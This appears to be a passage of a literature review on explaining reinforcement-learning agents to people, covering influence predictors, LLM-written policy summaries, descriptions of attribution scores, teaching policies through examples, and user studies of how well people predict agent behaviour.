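Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe explanations that refer to what an agent gained or lost during training. They train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase. It learns from the agent's experience without affecting its behaviour:

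U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c. The predictor ignores its sign because it measures only how strong the influence is.

When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, a program simulates both routes and averages each predictor's values along them. Suppose the stairs predictor averages 0.6 on the upper route and 0.1 on the lower one, while the goal predictor averages 0.7 on both. The program leaves out the goal and generates the explanation that going up would bring the agent near the stairs, so going down "feels safer".

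Reward decomposition gives similar information, but its components are what the agent adds up to choose an action. Influence predictors are separate from the agent, so they may disagree with it. In a simple grid world, their combined output matched the agent's action 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% where the influences exceeded a low threshold, and to above 90% at higher thresholds.

The formula also assumes that the agent takes whichever next action leads most strongly to the source. The predictor for the stairs therefore measures how easily the agent could reach them if it tried, not its risk of falling. An agent that always walks safely past the stairs could still get a high value.

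In the first experiment, 81 people predicted an agent's route around coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. They saw an explanation after each of three episodes, and the last two predictions counted.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Rated understandability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of rewards | 86% | 4.38 |
| Average action value of each route | 67% | 3.28 |
| Heatmap of the agent's values across the grid | 63% | 3.00 |
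| None | 55% | – |

With only about 20 people per group, the explanation of rewards did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two formats.

The second experiment used Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Alabdulkarim and colleagues replaced the pictures of objects with unrelated ones, so that the 96 participants couldn't rely on what they knew about such games. Among people who read about the influence of rewards, correct predictions rose from 41% before the explanation to 72% afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 28% for those who saw the agent's values and fell from 38% to 34% for those who saw no explanation.

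This is a large improvement on a task that participants couldn't work out from common sense. But the explanation listed what the agent would prioritise next, and participants had to say what it would do next or avoid, so the explanation may have nearly given away the answer. The experiments also compared numbers with sentences about rewards. A sentence that named the dangerous shape without calling it dangerous would have been a better test of whether people need to know the agent's aims.

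### Language models as writers

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the effect of wording alone. They train a decision tree to imitate an agent, then find the path through the tree that leads to the agent's action. The path is a list of checks, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble, which a language model turns into an explanation.

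Twenty-nine university students predicted an agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue task, before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with the language model's explanation as with no explanation, and 18 times as high as with a fixed template that stated the same path. These ratios imply that people did worse with the template than with no explanation. The language model's explanations didn't differ significantly from a human expert's.

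The same list of checks can therefore confuse people in one form and help them in another. But besides rewording the list, the language model supplies an aim that readers of the template have to work out themselves. For example, if the path checks only for unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

This inference can be wrong. When the model, GPT-4, saw examples of the agent's moves instead of the path, it tended to infer that the agent would clear rubble as soon as it found any. For agents that explored first, it identified the strategy in none of 20 ambiguous situations, compared with 90% when it had the path. The researchers had written the agents' strategies, so they could check the model's answers against them.

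Participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented content. They predicted far better with explanations based on the path than with those based on examples of moves, but liked the two about equally. Some accepted an explanation they knew didn't match the agent's strategy, reasoning that it could be true of another agent.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, asked a language model to summarise a whole policy from written records of 50 games. Of the 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a video of important moments. But their accuracy in matching a summary to the right agent did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents. For one agent, people who read the text were nonetheless significantly more confident.

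Six graduate students checked the summaries against videos of the agents. They agreed with about 82% of the points, counting partial matches as half. The check covered what the agents did, not why they did it. The language model was given only observations, actions and rewards, but one participant thought the text revealed the agent's "code", and another thought it explained the agent's odd turns.

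### Turning attribution scores into sentences

Language models can also describe attribution scores, though recent tests have covered predictions rather than reinforcement-learning agents. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested well-written descriptions of SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, a description of the wrong forecast raised confidence almost as much as a description of the right one.

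When the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs, the descriptions made the unreliable forecasts harder to recognise. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts without a description and only 15% with one. The descriptions reported the scores correctly but made them sound sensible. The readers were two language models standing in for non-experts, so people might respond differently.

Sentences can also misreport the scores. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the two smallest language models were right about whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction only 71–76% of the time. One model always named a person's checking account as the most important feature in a credit decision. Because the account was less often the top feature for women, the model named the right feature for 90% of men but only 65% of women. When nothing seemed to support an unfavourable decision,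 models sometimes gave a made-up reason.

A program can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the original scores and has the language model correct any mismatch. This makes the text match the scores, even if the scores misrepresent the policy. An invented reason could also pass if the numbers around it are right.

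### Teaching a policy by examples and tests

People could also learn a policy by watching it and testing themselves, as they learn mathematics from worked problems. Each example narrows down what the agent's reward could be. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, a demonstration shows that:

w · (features of the agent's route − features of another route) ≥ 0

Suppose a robot taxi loses 1 point for every step. If it takes two extra steps to avoid one square of mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least 2 points. If it crosses the mud rather than take four extra steps, the penalty is at most 4 points. A person who sees both examples can predict many other routes.

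In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of this taxi and of a robot that could ride a skateboard. Everyone saw demonstrations, took short tests and received feedback. One group only predicted routes, another also explained its predictions, and a third corrected wrong routes that were based on common mistakes.

None of the six hypotheses was supported. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, in how serious their mistakes were or in how demanding they found the learning. On a second test a day or so later, the groups that wrote explanations or corrected mistakes had improved slightly, while the other group had got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .59 for correct routes). Only 30 people took the second test, including 8 of the 13 who had explained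 their predictions.

Because every group learned from demonstrations, the experiment can't show how much demonstrations help. Training doesn't seem to remove all the difficulty, though, since people did much worse on the first test with the skateboard, where the costs were more closely balanced. Narayan also cites earlier work in which ordering lessons by difficulty and giving feedback improved people's predictions.

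Participants whose written explanations showed that they mostly reasoned about costs and rewards tended to predict better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the task. The first group may simply have been better at such puzzles, but their success fits the idea that people need to know what an agent gains or avoids.

### Poor wording or missing aims

The format of an explanation can affect whether people understand it and whether they notice it at all. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 20 people answered questions about teamwork better with one combined summary than with separate graphs for each agent, which they had to compare themselves. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), several people who received text explanations during a fast game didn't notice them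 until later sessions, while everyone who received spoken explanations noticed them. The two groups scored about the same.

Still, wording and training probably don't account for most of the difficulty. The biggest improvements came when the new wording also conveyed an aim, such as reaching the table, avoiding a dangerous shape or exploring before clearing rubble. The reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' experiment also helped people describe an agent's method. People's answers didn't improve when Silva and colleagues mostly changed the format.

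Information about an agent's aims doesn't help in every form, though. In the study by Towers and colleagues, a description of expected rewards did little to help people identify most of the goals. People can also sometimes infer an aim from inputs. GANterfactual-RL's altered screens, for example, helped people pick out the objects that mattered to an agent.

A direct test would need four groups and a task unfamiliar enough that people couldn't guess the agent's aims. Two groups would see only the decisive inputs, one as a table and the other as a sentence. The other two would also see what the agent gains or avoids, again as a table or a sentence. If wording is the main problem, both groups given sentences should predict well. If the missing aims are the problem, then among the groups shown only the inputs, the one given a sentence should do little better than the one given a table.
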